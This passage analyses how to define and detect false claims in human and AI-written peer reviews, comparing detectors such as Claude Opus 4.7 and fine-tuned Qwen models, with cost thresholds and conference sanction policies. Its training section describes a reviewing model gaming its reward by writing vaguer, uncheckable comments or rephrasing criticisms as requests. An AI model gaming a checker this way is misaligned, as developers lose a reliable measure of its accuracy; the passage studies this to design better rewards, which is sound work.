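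Most of their other results provide little evidence about factual accuracy. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that three former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, without knowing that one review in each pair came from an AI. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. But Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, explains that GPT-5.5 based its overall ranking on the two reviews alone, and a judge without the manuscript cannot tell that a confident criticism is false. When King and Worthington supplied the manuscript in a later check, the AI review still won at least 132 of 134 pairs.

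They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts separately, because a fluent review can earn a high score even when it has little basis in the paper. The result is in the same direction as the ICLR count. Per claim, Qwen3-235B hallucinated at approximately 38% of the human rate and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 7%, so "about a third" is close to the figure for Qwen3-235B, the weaker model. The agreement adds some support because the manuscripts come from a wide range of research, including qualitative studies, and the human reviewers had good reasons to be careful.

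Turner describes the same finding as a third as many incorrect claims, which is a count rather than a rate. If the AI reviews contained 40% more claims than the human reviews, as in the ICLR comparison, a third of the error rate per claim would mean nearly half as many errors per review.

The human reviewers could also consult supplementary files that Claude did not receive. A correct comment based on one of those files might look wrong to someone who has only the manuscript. This could inflate the human error rate, though probably not threefold.

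A broader definition might narrow the gap. Dolan mentions an earlier analysis of research summaries, in which chatbots overgeneralised scientific findings more often than human experts did. An AI reviewer that did the same could look more accurate than a person under the Sem-Detect rule, which excludes most overgeneralisations, but less accurate under the HalluPeer definition, which counts them.

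## Costs of conservative and broad definitions

Appendix B of the invented spam paper makes it practically certain that the reviewer's claim "The authors test no open-weight model" is false. A judge who knows this might still pass the claim under the Sem-Detect rule, because the rule may not count errors that a reviewer could make by skipping the appendix.

"Conservative" can describe two separate choices: what counts as an error, and how sure a checker must be before flagging one. The Sem-Detect prompt merges them by telling the judge both to be extremely conservative and to excuse plausible misunderstandings. A conference could instead count every misreading as an error but act only after someone confirms it, or count only invented content but look into any claim with at least a 10% chance of being invented.

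### How sure a checker must be

The second choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is an error under the chosen definition, $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. On average, flagging the claim costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and passing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a conference considers wrongly accusing a reviewer 19 times as bad as missing a false claim, it should accuse only when the probability that the claim is false is above 19/20, or 95%. For a private note to the reviewer, it might consider a miss four times as bad as an unnecessary note, which gives a threshold of 20%. Under the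 same definition of an error, a claim with a 60% chance of being false would justify the note but not the accusation.

The threshold can also vary by claim. A complaint that is a reviewer's main reason for rejecting a paper does more harm if it is false than a wrong number of computers does, so it is worth checking at a lower probability of error.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, so that about 20% of the claims given a 20% chance of being false are false. A high AUROC does not guarantee this. If a checker halved all its probabilities, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a claim at 60% would drop to 30% and no longer be flagged at a threshold of 50%. One remedy is to try several thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose mistakes do the least harm, but this takes a lot of labelling when false claims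 are rare.

A checker can also leave some cases undecided. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises methods that force a verdict when the prediction is too uncertain. Suppose a miss has a loss of 1, a wrongful accusation has a loss of 19, and asking a person who is always right has a loss of 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that a claim is hallucinated, passing it has an expected loss of $p$ and accusing the reviewer has an expected loss of $19(1-p)$. Expected loss is lowest when the checker passes claims with $p$ below 50%, accuses the reviewer when $p$ is above about 97%, and asks the person about everything in between.

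### Precision when errors are rare

If $\pi$ is the prevalence of errors, $r$ the checker's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Lin and colleagues ran detectors on the 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews that experts had searched by hand, finding errors in 20. They had trained the fine-tuned models only on errors planted in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Errors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 1,141) | Precision |
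|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 388 | 3% |

The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B looked much better on planted errors. Lin and colleagues trained it on ICLR reviews and tested it on NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained a planted error. Its precision was 87% and its recall was 85%, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. If only 1.7% of the reviews had contained errors, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 10%. The rarity of errors therefore explains most of the fall in precision from 87% to 7%. The rest comes from the higher false positive rate of 22% on the real reviews.

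The 7% is close to the 5.5% that experts confirmed when they manually checked 200 flags, although they checked passages and the table covers reviews.

Claude's result is impressive but rests on few cases. It was right about 17 of its 20 flags and found 17 of the 20 known errors, so the 95% interval for both precision and recall is roughly 64% to 95%. The experts probably missed some errors, so some of the "false alarms" in the table may be correct. Accounting for this might not make Claude look better, because it flagged only three reviews that the experts had not. If many more reviews contain errors, Claude missed nearly all of them.

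The detectors apparently flag whole reviews, so a detector can also get credit for catching an error when it flagged the review because of a different sentence. This matters most for detectors that flag a large share of reviews. One that flagged 22% of reviews at random would get credit for four or five of the 20 errors.

A broader definition also affects precision, because it counts more reviews as containing an error. If 27% of reviews contained an error, a detector with the recall and false positive rate of the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would have a precision of 63%. In practice, the recall and false positive rate would change too, since the additional errors might be harder to recognise.

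### Screening with a second judge

Lin and colleagues suggest using their fine-tuned detector as a first screen. It reduced the 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the 20 known errors. A person or a stronger model could then judge the 272, though a person would have to read about 13 correct reviews for each one with an error.

If Claude were the second judge and gave the same verdicts as before, it would find the same 17 errors, because the screen keeps all of them, and raise at most the same three false alarms. Claude would read 77% fewer reviews, but screening would not find any errors that Claude misses on its own.

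A conference that wants to catch the other three errors has to use the fine-tuned detector's flags directly and accept 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 83 times as harmful as a false alarm. That ratio might be reasonable if a false alarm only takes someone a few minutes to read, but it clearly isn't if each flag leads to an accusation.

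### The case for a conservative definition

Song and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a checker's wrong flag could discredit a reviewer who was right. They add that a missed error could make a wrong comment seem credible.

Duarte and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their main system, which detects who wrote a review. Training it on reviews from more language models raised its recall for AI-written reviews from 65% to 73% but lowered its precision from 96% to 88%. For every 100 AI-written reviews, it would have caught eight more but wrongly accused about seven more reviewers of having an AI write their review. They kept the original version because they consider a false accusation worse than a miss, and this choice makes sense even if it is only slightly worse.

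A conservative definition should also be easier to apply, at least if it requires a passage that contradicts the claim. An accuser can then put the reviewer's claim, "The threshold is 0.5", next to the paper's sentence that gives 0.2. There is only indirect evidence that people agree more under such a definition. Two members of Song and colleagues' team had a kappa of 0.70 for factual errors against everything else, and 0.66 when they also had to separate errors of judgment from unclear cases. Of their 38 disagreements, 21 involved the label "unclear". Nobody has published a similar figure for the Sem-Detect rule. Two people might agree that a claim is false and still disagree about whether the reviewer could plausibly have misunderstood the paper.

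The count from such a rule is hard to interpret because the label PASS covers both "correct" and "cannot tell". Suppose one reviewer of the spam paper makes 20 claims that the paper confirms, and another makes 20 that nobody can confirm or refute. Both would get a count of zero hallucinations. Duarte and colleagues themselves write that the judge classifies each claim as either hallucinated or unverifiable, although many of the claims it passes must be verifiable and true. Separate labels for supported, contradicted and unsettled claims would fix this without causing the judge to label more claims as hallucinated.

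The rule also favours vague reviewers, which may partly explain the low counts for AI reviews. Any count of errors has this problem to some extent, but it is worse under the Sem-Detect prompt, which mainly targets specific details, so a vague but misleading summary would usually pass. A fairer comparison would also count the specific claims that each reviewer got right.

### The case for a broad definition

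The complaint about the spam paper takes up the same space in the rebuttal whether the reviewer skipped Appendix B or invented the complaint, and an area chair who believes it makes the same mistake either way. Nearly all the factual errors in ReviewFact's natural language processing (NLP) comments are misreadings or oversights, so a definition that excludes them leaves out most of what authors need to correct.

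Broad definitions count false claims as hallucinations regardless of their cause, and many also count claims that the paper merely fails to support. There is a strong case for counting all false claims, but counting unsupported ones can penalise legitimate criticism.

Authors rarely provide support for criticisms of their own paper. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The gains come from data leakage," and the paper never discusses leakage. If a hallucination is defined as any claim the paper doesn't support, the authors could dismiss this comment as one. The reviewer may be too confident, but nobody has shown the claim to be false. The less authors disclose, the more criticisms they could dismiss this way.

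An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that checkers also do better when they look for contradictions than for support. The decision model Jev had an AUROC of 63.0% when given eight differently worded questions about whether an NLP paper supports a premise, and 67.6% when given eight about whether the paper contradicts it. The labels follow a broad definition, but only 8 of the 308 errors are claims with no basis in the paper, so a checker would have missed few errors by ignoring such claims. The result might differ for AI reviews with more invented content.

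A reasonable compromise is to count every claim that the paper contradicts as an error, whatever its cause, and to record unsupported claims separately. "The authors test no open-weight model" would count as an error, and the comment about leakage would be recorded as unsupported. An invented dataset would also count as an error if someone searched the whole paper and found no trace of it, because the claim that the authors used it would then be false.

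### Whether the definition explains the weak results

Claude found most of the known errors in the NeurIPS reviews with almost no false alarms, while GPT-5.5 and PremiseCheck did only somewhat better than guessing on ReviewFact. The two tests also used different models, reviews and ways of finding errors, so these results don't establish that blatant errors are easy to detect and broader ones are hard.

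AUROC puts the results on one scale. For a checker that only answers yes or no, it is $(1 + r - f)/2$ if ties count as half. On the NeurIPS reviews, Claude's verdicts have an AUROC of 92%, and those of Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning have 83%. On ReviewFact, GPT-5.5 had between 63% and 68%. Qwen3-32B is older and much smaller than GPT-5.5, so the strength of the models doesn't explain the gap.

The definition does matter in one comparison. On natural-science comments, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 67.8% for factual errors, but only 57.8% when the labels also counted errors of judgment. PremiseCheck's AUROC fell from 67.5% to 53.5%. On machine learning comments, GPT-5.5's AUROC rose from 66.9% to 81.5%, but the second figure comes from a different set of comments with only 16 errors.

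That comparison shows what happens when the ReviewFact definition becomes broader, but not that a narrower one would produce good results. The ReviewFact errors closest to flat contradictions are neglect errors, which falsely claim that something is missing. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 67.8% on these, compared with 59.5% on misunderstandings and 63.2% on all NLP errors. Counting only neglect would close less than a quarter of the gap between that 63.2% and Qwen3-32B's 83%. HalluPeer's written definition is also at least as broad as ReviewFact's, so the wording can't explain why HalluPeer's real errors were easier to find.

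Differences in the data are a better explanation. Lin and colleagues' experts recorded errors they noticed while reading whole reviews, and a model probably detects the same ones. ReviewFact's NLP errors come from annotators who worked sentence by sentence and could read the authors' replies. ReviewFact's labels also contain mistakes, and its checkers usually see one comment without the rest of the review. Annotators attributed 18 of the 164 sampled PremiseCheck failures to evidence outside the paper's text, so reading that text could not have settled them.

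To separate these explanations, researchers could label each error in one set of reviews by type and by how clearly the paper contradicts it, then run the same model on all the reviews. Until then, Claude's 85% is weak evidence that checkers can already find blatant errors reliably, because that figure may apply only to errors that people also find easily.

### Sanctions against reviewers

A definition used to justify sanctions should be conservative in both senses. The evidence must be a passage that contradicts the claim or, if the claim is that something exists, a search of the whole document that doesn't find it. The threshold should be high, and a person should confirm the error.

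Duarte and colleagues quote ICLR's 2026 rules as making any review with false claims a breach of the code of ethics, but the ICLR statement covers only very poor reviews. The penalties include rejecting the reviewer's own papers.

In their policy on language models, the ICLR organisers explain that the code forbids researchers from "deliberately" making false claims. A reviewer who makes a false claim because they skipped an appendix has not done so deliberately. But the same policy holds reviewers responsible for falsehoods that an LLM writes for them, even if the reviewers did not notice the errors. These rules are easier to reconcile if a conference first decides whether a claim is false and then considers how much the reviewer is to blame. The Sem-Detect rule reverses that order, because a possible excuse determines whether the claim counts as an error.

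ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* goes further and makes any LLM-generated falsehood in a review subject to disciplinary action. Reviewers who use an LLM to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. Comparing the two texts could provide evidence of whether the reviewer or the LLM introduced an error, which the finished review alone lacks. If the complaint about open-weight models appears only in the final review, it probably came from the LLM.

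A fully automatic system would make too many mistakes at this scale. ICLR 2026 had 76,139 reviews. If errors were as common in them as in the hand search and Claude Opus 4.7 performed as it did there, it would flag about 1,100 reviews correctly and about 200 wrongly. Its 85% precision is below the 95% threshold in the earlier example, so a person would have to check the flags.

People made the final decisions at ICLR. The organisers ran two detectors of AI text and told area chairs only about reviews that both classed as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs treated this as one aspect of a review's quality. At least three people looked at each paper before it was rejected for fake references, and authors could appeal. The software used to check references had also flagged real works, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English.

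The largest recent penalties were for prohibited LLM use rather than false claims. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had used LLMs after agreeing not to. The organisers said they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so these figures do not show how many of the reviews contained false claims.

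### Private feedback to reviewers

A private note can cover misreadings, false premises and even unsupported claims, because a reviewer who disagrees can ignore it. The threshold for sending a note can be low, since a single wrong one does little harm, but it can't be too low. If only 7% of notes are right, reviewers will probably stop reading them and miss the correct ones too.

ICLR tried private feedback in 2025, though mainly to make reviews clearer and more specific. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received suggestions by email after submitting their reviews. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment.

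One published example shows why such a tool also needs a fact-checker. A reviewer had complained that the authors tested their method mainly on one family of language models. The tool praised the reviewer's proposal to test another family and suggested asking the authors to explain their choice, but it did not mention whether the paper already contained such a test. If the complaint was false, this advice would have improved its presentation without correcting the error.

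A note about the spam paper could read, "Appendix B reports a test with an open-weight model. Does this answer your point?" The reviewer can check the appendix in a minute and judge whether it does. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that reviewers would accept such a note more readily than a verdict that their criticism is wrong.

### Help for area chairs

An area chair needs to know about any false claim that could affect the decision, so misreadings and false premises should count as hallucinations. A ranked list is more useful than a verdict on every comment, because the area chair can stop reading when time runs out. The checker should rank comments by how much they matter to the recommendation and how likely they are to be wrong, and show the doubtful premise and the relevant passage.

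Unsupported claims need a separate list here. An area chair may want to ask the reviewer for evidence of data leakage, but should not discount the concern just because the paper does not mention it.

### Comparing models

When the aim is to compare reviewers or models, the threshold matters less than using the same definition and an equally accurate judge for each. If a judge flags a share $q$ of a model's claims, and its recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ are known, the true share of errors is

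$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose a judge with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 5% of one model's claims and 3% of another's. Correcting for the judge's mistakes gives error rates of about 3.8% and 1.3%, so the first model's error rate is three times the second's, although its claims were flagged less than twice as often. The correction fails if the judge's false positive rate is higher for one writer's style than for another's, so researchers should measure recall and the false positive rate separately for human and AI text.

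Researchers should also report contradicted and unsupported claims separately, because a single total can hide differences between human and AI reviews. In the ReviewCritique annotations, the two had similar rates of factual error overall, but baseless statements were far more common in the AI reviews.

### Training

A careless definition does the most damage in training, because the model adapts to whatever the checker rewards. If "cannot tell" counts as a pass, a model can improve its score by writing comments that nobody can check. If every unsupported claim counts as an error, the model may learn to stop raising suspicions that the paper does not address, including correct ones.

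PaperCritic requires clear support for a reward, so uncheckable comments bring no benefit, but its reviewer still learned to phrase many criticisms as requests. A training score therefore needs to reward specific, important points separately. Developers should also have people read samples of the output, because a falling error count could mean that the model has become more accurate or only vaguer.
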